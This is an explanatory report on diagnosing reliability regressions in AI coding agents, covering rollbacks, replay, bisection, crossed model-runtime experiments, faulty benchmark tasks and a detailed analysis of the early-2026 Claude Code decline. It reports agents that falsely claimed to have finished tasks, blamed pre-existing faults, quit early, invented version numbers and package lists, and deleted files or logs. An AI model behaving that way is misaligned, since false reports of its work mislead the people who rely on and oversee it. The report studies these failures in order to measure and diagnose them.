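If failures become less frequent when the operator restores the old runtime and changes nothing else, that is evidence that the new runtime was causing some of them. The evidence is stronger if the failures return when the operator reinstalls the new version. A single rollback may coincide with a week that would have had few failures anyway, but it is hard to explain by chance a failure rate that falls with the rollback and rises with the reinstall twice.

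Reinstalling an older version doesn't always undo an upgrade. OpenClaw 2026.8.1, for example, deleted the follow-ups stored by earlier versions. A new version may also change the format of saved conversations. The operator should therefore roll back the data too, or test the old version on a copy of the data made before the upgrade.

An operator can roll back a hosted model only while the provider still offers the old version. Providers withdraw models, as Groq did with the Llama model in the browser-agent experiment. With an open-weight model, the operator can keep a copy of the weights, but also needs the old serving software and its settings to reproduce the old behaviour.

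### Replay saved tasks

After a rollback on the live system, the two versions have still handled different requests in different weeks. Replaying saved tasks removes that problem. The operator takes requests from before the change, restores a copy of the records as they were at the time, and runs each request several times under both versions. It is best to alternate between the versions so that any change the provider makes during the test affects both.

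The operator can replay a task from the start or continue a saved conversation from just before the failure. Some faults appear only after a long history, so starting again with a fresh prompt would miss them. However, the old model and runtime produced the saved history, and the new combination might never have reached the same point.

Replay can't fully recreate live conditions. Real users answer questions, change their minds and complain. Other people edit the same calendar, the mail service slows down, and the provider limits requests at busy times. Saved tool results can reproduce some of this, but only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the record. It is good evidence against the new version if it fails more often in a replay, but if both versions do equally well, the fault may still depend on something the replay left out.

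#### When the test itself is faulty

The saved tasks and the program that scores them can also cause apparent failures. Kirgis and colleagues checked the airline tasks in tau-bench, another version of the customer-service simulation in Advani's study. The agent has to follow a written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database, a tool or the scoring had an error. For example, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

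The researchers measured how often an agent passed a task on all five attempts. The average for 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The two averages imply that agents passed the faulty tasks consistently only about 1.6% of the time. Anyone who relied on the original score would have blamed the agents for failures that no agent could reliably avoid. (The researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the average. But they also checked each task by hand.)

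After an upgrade, a model that follows the policy more carefully will fail more often if the answer key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such errors by finding tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. An operator can likewise check the answer key for any task that the old model passed and the new one fails.

Language models can help find faulty tasks but shouldn't make the final decision. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Both caught nearly all of the 25 that the researchers had identified by hand, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on sound tasks. A separate team at Amazon also checked the benchmark by hand and agreed with the researchers on 41 of the 50 tasks.

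Scoring faults can also affect one runtime more than another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three runtimes. Two of the runtimes gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the scoring program used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the scoring program then crashed. Counting those crashes as failures would make a comparison slightly unfair to those two runtimes.

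### Search the versions by halves

If a replay shows that the new runtime is worse, the operator may have dozens of releases to search. The operator can use bisection, which starts by testing the release in the middle. If that release is good, the fault came later, and if it is bad, the fault was already there. Each test halves the number of candidates, so finding the first bad release among 32 takes five tests.

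Bisection was designed for faults that appear every time, but agents fail unpredictably. A release that fails 41.25% of the time still succeeds on most runs, so the operator needs to run a batch of tasks on each release tested. Suppose good releases fail 10% of the time and bad ones 41.25%. If the operator runs 40 tasks on each release and calls it bad when ten or more fail, a good release will be called bad about 0.5% of the time, and a bad one will be called good about 1% of the time. Testing five releases takes 200 runs and has at most about a 5% chance of identifying the wrong release.

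For a rise from 10% to 15%, each batch would have to be many times larger. Bisection also assumes that the fault stays once it has appeared. If a developer fixed the fault and later reintroduced it, bisection will find only one of the two releases that introduced it.

### Cross two runtimes with two models

To separate the runtime from the model, the operator can run the same tasks in all four combinations. Suppose the operator uses 80 saved tasks and treats the standing instructions as part of the runtime. These are the failures in each cell:

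| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old runtime | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| New runtime | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 33 of 80 (41.25%) |

The failure rate rose by 31.25 points between the old combination and the new one. The other two cells show where the rise came from:

- **Runtime:** changing only the runtime raises the rate from 10% to 37.5%, or 27.5 points.
- **Model:** changing only the model raises it from 10% to 12.5%, or 2.5 points.
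- **Interaction:** these two effects would add up to a rate of 40%. The actual rate is 41.25%, so 1.25 points come from the combination.

The runtime caused most of the rise. Its effect has a 95% interval of about 15 to 40 points, so it is clearly real. The other two effects could easily be zero. The interval runs from −7 to 12 points for the model and from −17 to 19 for the interaction. (Comparing the results task by task, as Miller recommends, would usually narrow these ranges.)

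Now suppose the results had been different:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old runtime | 8 of 80 (10%) | 9 of 80 (11.25%) |
| New runtime | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) |

The rise is similar, at 32.5 points, but the new runtime alone adds only 2.5 points and the new model alone adds 1.25. The other 28.75 points appear only when the two are used together. The rise can't be attributed to the runtime or the model alone, because each works well with the older version of the other.

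An operator who tried only one rollback would not discover that the high failure rate comes from combining the new runtime with the new model. Restoring the old runtime would cut the rate from 42.5% to 11.25%, and restoring the old model would cut it to 12.5%, so the operator would blame whichever one they rolled back. Since either rollback removes most of the failures, the operator can choose the easier one.

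With the same number of tasks in each cell, the standard error of the interaction between runtime and model is about twice that of the runtime's effect averaged over both models. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Whether the two changes interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose the new model doubles the failure rate from 10% to 20%, the new runtime does the same, and together they raise it to 40%. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is ten points, because adding both separate increases to the original 10% gives only 30%, but measured in ratios there is no interaction, because each change doubles the rate whether or not the other is present. The operator should choose the scale before looking at the results.

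### The Pi edit tool

A fault in Pi, a runtime for coding agents, is a real example of an interaction between model and runtime. Pi's file-editing tool takes a list of edits, each with two fields, the old text and the new text. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields such as "requireUnique", "matchCase" and "oldText2". Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. In the calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct. Older Claude models didn't have this problem with the same tool.

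Anthropic's own Claude Code would have hidden the fault, because a call that fails in Pi could succeed in Claude Code. Ronacher examined its code and found that it discards unknown fields, accepts several alternative names for the same field and repairs some badly formed text. Ronacher didn't measure how often the newer models add fields in Claude Code, so one of the four cells is based on reading the code, not on an experiment.

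Ronacher couldn't reproduce the fault with a fresh request to edit a file. It appeared only when the agent had already read files and diagnosed a problem, and Ronacher needed another user's saved sessions to see it at all. When Ronacher continued that user's session with Opus 4.8, about 20% of the calls failed. Ronacher then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the model's earlier reasoning from the history | The failure rate fell by half |
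| Turn on strict tool invocation | The failures stopped |

Under strict tool invocation, the serving stack blocks any token that would break the tool's required format, so the model can't write a field the tool doesn't have. Removing the reasoning helped in this case, but losing part of the reasoning history was a fault in Claude Code in early 2026. The 20% failure rate comes from a single user's session, and Ronacher doesn't give the number of trials, so it may not be typical of Pi.

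Ronacher hypothesizes that training caused the fault. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler format, with one old text, one new text and an optional extra setting. If Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something similar, a call with a stray field would still have completed the task and earned a reward. The models might have learned that an edit can have one more field, and might make up a name for it in Pi because they haven't learned one there. This would explain why the made-up names vary so much. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how the company trained the models. Ronacher also tested several of OpenAI's Codex models and found no such problem.

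An operator can repair the fault without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Going back to an older model would work, and so would strict tool invocation, which keeps the better model. However, Anthropic limits how complex a tool's definition can be in strict mode.

### Which usually matters more?

Several research groups have run crossed experiments on a larger scale, and their answers differ. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three runtimes on 100 programming tasks and found that the runtime mattered much more. Bulut found the reverse on two public leaderboards, and so did *SWE-Bench Pro V2*:

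| Study | Models and runtimes | Effect of the model | Effect of the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 points | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 10 and 10 | 81% of variation in ability | 14% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 26 and 18 | 91% of variation in ability | 5% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 and 3 | 2.7% of variation in outcomes | 0.3% |

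The percentages in the last row are small because they are shares of all the variation in success and failure, 32% of which came from differences between easy and hard tasks. The model still accounted for about nine times as much of the variation as the runtime did.

The studies disagree largely because they compared different things. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose very different runtimes and models with similar leaderboard scores. The simplest runtime had no retries and no way to shorten the context, while the most elaborate checked its work at each step and could return to an earlier state. Leaderboards contain a much wider range of models. The SWE-bench Verified submissions that Bulut analysed span almost three years, during which models improved greatly. An operator who replaces a model with its immediate successor and also rewrites the runtime is closer to the situation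 in the first study.

Averages can also hide a model and runtime that work badly together. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of runtime made little difference overall, but the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two runtimes. Bulut tried to predict the success rate of a model in a given runtime from the model's results in other runtimes and the runtime's results with other models. The predictions were off by an average of about seven points on SWE-bench Verified and four on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They may be accurate enough for choosing a model, but they could easily miss a rise in failures from 10% to 15%.

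Small grids can exaggerate interactions between models and runtimes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between runtimes, but some gaps were as small as half a point. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that the ranking of three models depended on the runtime, but it used only 15 tasks per cell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the four runtimes. With 15 tasks, each is worth 6.7 points, so much of the reordering could be chance.

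### Model family or manner of serving?

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, studied a different behaviour, whether an agent replies when another user challenges its forum post. An earlier study had found that an agent declined to reply more often when it could see the challenge than when it knew only that someone had responded. That study attributed the pattern to the way the agent was served. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan tested this by running Claude Opus 4.7 both inside Claude Code and directly through the API, along with several other models:

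| Model and manner of serving | Declined, challenge visible | Declined, challenge hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 20.0% | +31.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through the API | 40.5% | 35.4% | +5.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 through the API | 6.8% | 2.0% | +4.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20B on the researchers' server | 23.6% | 65.9% | −42.3 points |

How Claude was served changed the size of the effect about sixfold, but not its direction. The direction was associated with whether the model's weights had been released. All five tests of closed models showed a positive difference. Of the four open-weight models, two showed a clear negative difference and two showed little or none.

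This is reasonable evidence that the runtime alone didn't create the pattern, but weaker evidence that having open or closed weights explains it. The closed models came from only two companies and were probably far larger than the open ones, which had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, so size or training could account for the difference. The researchers also never ran the open-weight models inside an agent runtime, so the results don't cover every combination of model and runtime.

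The same paper describes a runtime effect that looked like a silent change of model version. In Claude Code, the name "opus" referred to whichever version was current. Under that name, the agent ran on Opus 4.6 and declined 32% of challenges in a forum about building computers. When the researchers specified Opus 4.7, it declined 7%. Of the 25-point difference, they attributed only about 2.5 points to the version, 12.5 to Claude Code's software and 10 to its standing instructions.

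Those figures may describe an interaction between the runtime and the model. Opus 4.7 declined 7% of the challenges inside Claude Code and 8% without it, so the runtime made almost no difference to that model. If the runtime and its instructions added more than 20 points for Opus 4.6, they did so only with that older model. Each cell in the breakdown had only 40 cases and a margin of about 15 points either way, so the division is a rough guide.

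### Assign live tasks at random

The strongest method is to assign real requests to different versions at random. Each group then gets a similar mix of tasks, and anything the provider changes during the test affects all groups at once. An operator can run the crossed design on live work by randomising both the runtime and the model. A session should stay with the version that started it, because switching halfway would mix the effects of the two versions.

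Random assignment exposes some users to a version the operator suspects is worse, so it is unsuitable for work where a broken promise could do serious harm. Collecting enough promises also takes time, and the operator can't include a model that the provider has already withdrawn.

Funnel, a company that uses an internal data agent called Reef, ran a test of this kind on two models. As armincat (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes, Reef assigned each new task at random to Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight GLM-5.2 and kept it there through any follow-up questions:

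| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per model call | 7.8 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Average tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |

GLM responded more than twice as fast but took 14% longer to complete a task. It repeated the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Every query succeeded, so an error log would not have revealed the problem.

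The account omits the number of tasks, which makes the averages hard to interpret. Together, the two extreme runs contained 367 repeated queries. If GLM handled 50 tasks, those queries alone would have added about seven tool calls to its average, nearly the whole difference between the models. A median would have been more informative. The account also leaves out how often either model completed its tasks correctly.

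Since Funnel assigned the tasks at random, the choice of model probably caused the extra tool calls. But when the company looked into the runs, it found faults in the runtime. Some of the saved instructions referred to database tables and fields that didn't exist. At least one tool description was ambiguous, and nothing stopped an agent from repeating a call indefinitely. Opus had worked around most of these problems, so the company didn't notice them until it tried another model. A randomised test of two models measures the effect of swapping one for the other in a particular runtime, and the best repair may still be to the runtime. armincat reports that GLM-5.2 later worked well in Reef but gives no figures. Repeating the randomised test after the repairs would have shown how much of the difference they removed.

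## What caused the Claude Code decline of early 2026, and how was it found?

Users of Claude Code can run few of these comparisons themselves, because Anthropic trains the model, serves it and writes the runtime, and can change any of them overnight. In early 2026, many users complained that the agent had become careless and quick to give up. Some published measurements, and Anthropic later explained its findings, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind.

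On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo wrote that since February the agent had ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't completed. The complaint included an audit of the agent's logs.

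### What the audit measured

The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, who posted the full text of the audit as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). They contain 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April, mostly from work on a compiler called IREE. Most of the January logs were missing, and Vanik says Claude had deleted them. Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, analysed the data and wrote the report.

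Several of the measures come straight from the record of tool calls and interruptions:

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code or duplicate something already there. The ratio of reads to edits doesn't show whether any particular edit was wrong.

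The measure closest to follow-through was the stop hook. Claude Code can run a user's script whenever the agent is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases. If it found one, it stopped the turn from ending and told the agent to continue working. It could do this only once per turn, to avoid trapping the agent in a loop. The audit sorts the alerts from 8 to 25 March into five categories:

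| Category | Alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a fault | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission to go on | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blaming the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

The headline figure was 173 alerts in 17 days, or about ten a day, compared with none at all before 8 March. (The categories add up to only 149, and the audit's daily counts add up to 176.)

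### The inference about reasoning

The audit attributed the decline to the model having begun to reason less before acting. Claude Code's logs used to include the text of that reasoning, but it disappeared from Vanik's logs between 5 and 12 March. Each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a coded string that tends to be longer when the text is longer. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97, so the audit used the signatures to estimate the length of the missing text.

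By this estimate, the median block length fell from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After the text disappeared completely, the median was about 600. The audit concluded that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and that hiding the text had kept users from noticing.

The estimates don't support a link between hiding the reasoning and reducing it, because nearly all of the estimated fall came before the reasoning was hidden. The quality measures did get worse around 8 March, when more than half of the reasoning blocks had lost their text, but Anthropic had also made another change to Claude Code within days of that date.

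### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who heads the Claude Code team, replied on the issue tracker and the forum Hacker News that the setting that hid the reasoning affected only the display. The setting made Claude Code faster because it no longer had to produce summaries of the reasoning for users to read. This implies that the text in the older logs was a summary, in which case the audit had estimated the length of the summaries, not the reasoning itself.

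Cherny then named two changes that could have affected how much the model reasoned. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code adopted "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides on each turn how long to reason. On 3 March (Anthropic later gave the date as 4 March), the default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 dropped from high to medium. Cherny said that an in-product message had announced the second change, and advised users who wanted more reasoning to set the effort back to high.

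Several users replied that they had already been using high effort. One supplied the IDs of five sessions, and Cherny confirmed from Anthropic's records that every request in them was sent with high effort. In these sessions the agent had made up a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. Cherny found that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He now suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off.

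One user reported a huge improvement from that remedy, but the user who had supplied the sessions soon had similar failures with adaptive thinking off. The audit's author wrote in the same discussion that the decline had persisted even with maximum effort and adaptive thinking disabled, and blamed a hidden subscription limit that varied with the load on Anthropic's servers.

### The three changes in Anthropic's postmortem

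On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write briefly | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

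The changes affected Claude Code and the related Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic said that its API and the servers that run the models were unaffected. In this report's terms, all three changes were runtime faults.

#### Lower default effort

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April, five days after Laurenzo's complaint, the company restored the old default and called the switch to medium the wrong trade-off.

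This was a deliberate decision, not a bug. Anyone who had set the effort explicitly should have seen no difference. That fits the uneven pattern of complaints, but it doesn't explain why some users reported a decline at high effort.

#### The bug that deleted reasoning

The model normally sees its reasoning from earlier turns, which helps it remember why it made an edit or chose a tool. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of a recent prompt so that the next request costs less. After an hour without activity, the copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to reduce that cost by removing old reasoning once, when the user returned.

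Suppose a user asks Claude Code to repair a set of tests and comes back 90 minutes later. The user's next message was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Because of the bug, every later request in that session cleared it again, leaving the model with only its most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning from the current turn. The agent kept working, but with less and less memory of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

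Each deletion also changed the prompt, so the servers couldn't reuse their saved copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.

#### The instruction to be brief

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the line for several weeks and found no decline.

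During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. This is only modest evidence that the line did harm, because the drop was reported from one test among many, Anthropic gave no margin of error, and identical runs can differ by as much. However, a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, and the line was easy to remove, so withdrawing it was reasonable even on weak evidence.

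A limit on final replies could also directly affect follow-through, because an agent restricted to 100 words may not mention the part of the job it didn't finish. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened.

### Why it looked like one broad decline

The three changes affected different users at different times. A user on default effort who always started fresh sessions would have noticed a decline from 4 March and a recovery on 7 April. A user who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight would have had trouble only from 26 March to 10 April. Someone who wrote in a forum that the agent was fine again could therefore be right about one fault while a different fault still affected other users. Together, the reports suggested a vague, fluctuating decline with no starting date.

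Ordinary variation in Claude's output made the decline harder to see. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual mix of good and bad feedback. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion of the postmortem, one participant had asked Claude for the same implementation plan four times without changing the model's settings. The first and last plans were excellent, and the two between them were much worse.

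Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned another explanation, that users had got used to what once seemed magical and were noticing more flaws. This may account for some complaints, but it can't explain a bug that Anthropic found in its own code. When the article appeared on 16 April, Anthropic's public explanation was still the change in default effort. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug six days earlier, and it introduced the instruction to be brief on the day the article appeared.

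### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems users had reported. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. One ran on Anthropic's servers, for internal users only, and changed how messages were queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version.

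The bug also required a session that had been idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff, and finding the cause took more than a week. A test that runs a fresh session to the end without a pause will never trigger it. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, objected that they are routine. Willison had 11 open at the time and estimated spending more time in them than in new sessions.

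The instruction to be brief was hard to catch because a small set of tests would usually miss a small drop in performance. If an agent passes 70% of tasks, detecting a drop to 67% with 80% power takes about 3,800 attempts on each version, by the formula used earlier for small audits.

Some projects don't run tests of this kind. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of versions of the coding agent Qwen Code, found that the project had automated checks for whether the software worked but none for how well the agent did its tasks. Two releases that increased token use by 139% and 182% passed every check.

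Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to test every change to the standing instructions on each model, and to release risky changes gradually. It also ran its code-review tool on the code that caused the reasoning bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

### Do the three changes explain the audit?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The symptoms do, but the dates don't:

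| Finding in the audit | Date | Listed change that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit fell from 6.3 to 2.8 | Between the weeks of 2 and 16 February | None |
| Estimated reasoning fell by two-thirds | By late February | None |
| The stop hook gave 173 alerts | 8 to 25 March | Lower default effort |
| Interruptions nearly doubled | From 24 March | Lower default effort, and the reasoning bug from 26 March |

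Most of the fall in reads per edit came before 4 March, when the first of the three changes took effect. The stop hook's published record ends on 25 March, the day before the reasoning bug appeared, so that bug can't have caused any of the alerts it contains. The data end on 1 April, two weeks before the instruction to be brief was added.

That leaves the lower default effort as the only listed change that could explain the alerts, and it may not have applied to Vanik, who reported a month of shallow reasoning at maximum effort but didn't say when that setting took effect. If it was in place throughout March, none of the three changes explains the stop hook's figures. The estimates of reasoning length also suggest that the lower default didn't affect Vanik, since they were no lower after 12 March than in the first days of the month.

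The most likely explanation for the February decline is the arrival of Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking, a new way of allocating the model's reasoning. Cherny dated both to 9 February, and the published audit doesn't separate sessions by model. Willison wrote that the models themselves were not to blame, which is a fair summary of the three faults in the postmortem, but nobody has shown whether the February decline was caused by the model, the runtime or the user's own work. Testing the old and new models with both the old and new versions of Claude Code could have helped to settle this.

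One user compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 at high effort on the same plan for reorganising some code, and found the newer model slower and much worse. But this was a single task, and Opus 4.6 appeared to remember an earlier failed attempt at it. Two other participants in the April discussion reported a decline while using Claude models outside Claude Code, one through GitHub's Copilot and the other in Pi. If they were right, faults in Claude Code can't be the whole explanation. However, they gave impressions rather than measurements, in a discussion about how bad Claude had become.

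Cherny's finding about turns without reasoning is also missing from the postmortem. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a practitioner's running analysis of the case, suggests that these turns may have been an effect of the reasoning bug or the medium default, or that the finding didn't survive further investigation. The medium default can be ruled out for the five sessions, because they ran at high effort. The reasoning bug is also a poor fit, because it deleted reasoning the model had already produced, whereas Cherny reported turns on which the model had produced none. The user who supplied the sessions also dated the first glaring failure to 20 March, six days before the bug appeared.

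The same analysis describes a cut in how long Anthropic's servers kept processed prompts. In one user's records of 119,866 requests, the usual time fell from an hour to five minutes between 6 and 8 March, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was intentional. After the postmortem, *Thinking Depth Regression* attributed the resulting costs to the reasoning bug instead, but the bug can't have caused costs that rose almost three weeks before it existed.

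Other complaints remain unresolved. InfoQ reports that users found Claude Code handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. After Anthropic said it had withdrawn the line telling the model to be brief, another user found such instructions still in the prompt and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the improvement that followed as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five problems at once, and the user had no comparison to separate the effects of addressing each one.

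### How good was the audit?

The audit covered more than 230,000 tool calls, too many for chance to explain the larger shifts. But nearly all of the data came from one user's projects, so another team might have seen a smaller change or none. The audit also had no control group, such as the same tasks run through the API or on an older version.

The baseline rests on less data than the total suggests. The audit's percentages imply that the agent made only about 1,200 edits between 30 January and 12 February, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. The first weekly figure, 21.8 reads per edit, covers at most three days. The ratio was 6.3 the following week, so part of the apparent decline depends on where the baseline begins.

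Vanik's workload also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. After 8 March, Vanik stopped running many sessions at once. Agents that start new projects, search code for one another or work without close supervision may read and edit in different proportions even if the model is the same. The audit mentions the expansion when discussing costs but doesn't adjust its quality measures for it.

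The stop hook's count of zero alerts before 8 March is the weakest of the well-known figures. Vanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour it was meant to catch, adding each phrase after a specific incident. The audit doesn't give the date the script was first run. If Vanik installed it around 8 March, it could not have produced earlier alerts, however the agent behaved. Searching the saved February transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fairer comparison, but the audit doesn't mention such a search. Even that comparison would favour February somewhat, because the phrases came from the later period.

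An alert also didn't always mean a broken promise. Almost half of the 149 categorised alerts were for statements such as "not caused by my changes", which are sometimes true. Vanik's script counted them all as violations because the project's rules for the agent stated that no fault was pre-existing. Only 62 were for stopping early, asking permission or blaming the session's length. The script also couldn't catch an agent that stopped halfway and confidently reported success.

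The audit's count of requests to the model in February is almost certainly incomplete. It lists 1,498 requests, but Vanik typed 5,608 prompts that month, and each prompt normally needs at least one request. This makes the reported 80-fold rise, to 119,341 requests in March, unreliable, though the audit presents much of it as waste caused by the decline. The estimated rise in monthly cost, from $345 to $42,121, is unreliable for the same reason.

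The evidence for rationing by server load is similarly fragile. The audit estimated reasoning length for each hour of the day and found that the ratio between the best and worst hours had grown from 2.6 to 8.8. But the best hour in the later period contained only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next best had only 50. Excluding those two hours brings the ratio back to 2.6.

Despite these faults, the audit correctly found that something had gone wrong and that reduced reasoning was part of it. Anthropic confirmed both, at least for users on the default setting. Vanik had also kept logs from before the complaints began. Most users had not, and Vanik warned that Claude Code deleted old sessions after 20 days by default. But the logs lacked the information needed to separate the effects of a new model, a new default, a display change and a heavier workload, which all arrived within about five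 weeks. Vanik blamed the display change, which was the most visible of the four and probably the only one that had no effect on the work.

### Two earlier inquiries

Anthropic had a similar episode in 2025, when three faults in its serving stack overlapped in August and September. Those faults affected the API, so they could reach customers who had never used Claude Code. One of them, a routing error, sent at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same kind of server as the first, so some users were affected far more than others. The error peaked at 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service.

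Anthropic said its tests had missed the 2025 faults because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. After the 2026 postmortem, a user on Hacker News asked why those tests hadn't caught the new faults. Anthropic didn't explain this in the postmortem, but tests that send requests straight to the API would have bypassed Claude Code, where all three faults were.

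OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent Codex in October 2025 and reached a less tidy answer. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that it had found no single large cause. The team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the public set-up, removed more than 60 optional settings from the system, and linked each complaint to the hardware that had served it. It found several smaller problems:

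- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it.
- More sessions were using compaction, and results got worse each time a session was compacted.
- When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which could lose the file if something interrupted the agent.
- A bug in how the servers picked tokens made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

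The team also tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no regression. It noticed that users were connecting more tools to Codex, which could make the agent perform worse without any change by OpenAI.

The inquiry missed at least one fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer Fitch, a security change in version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, could alter the environment in which Codex ran other programs. Fitch says the programs then fell back to other behaviour with no obvious error message. The fault appeared only in the released version and only on computers set up in certain ways, so tests on a standard machine could easily pass. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.
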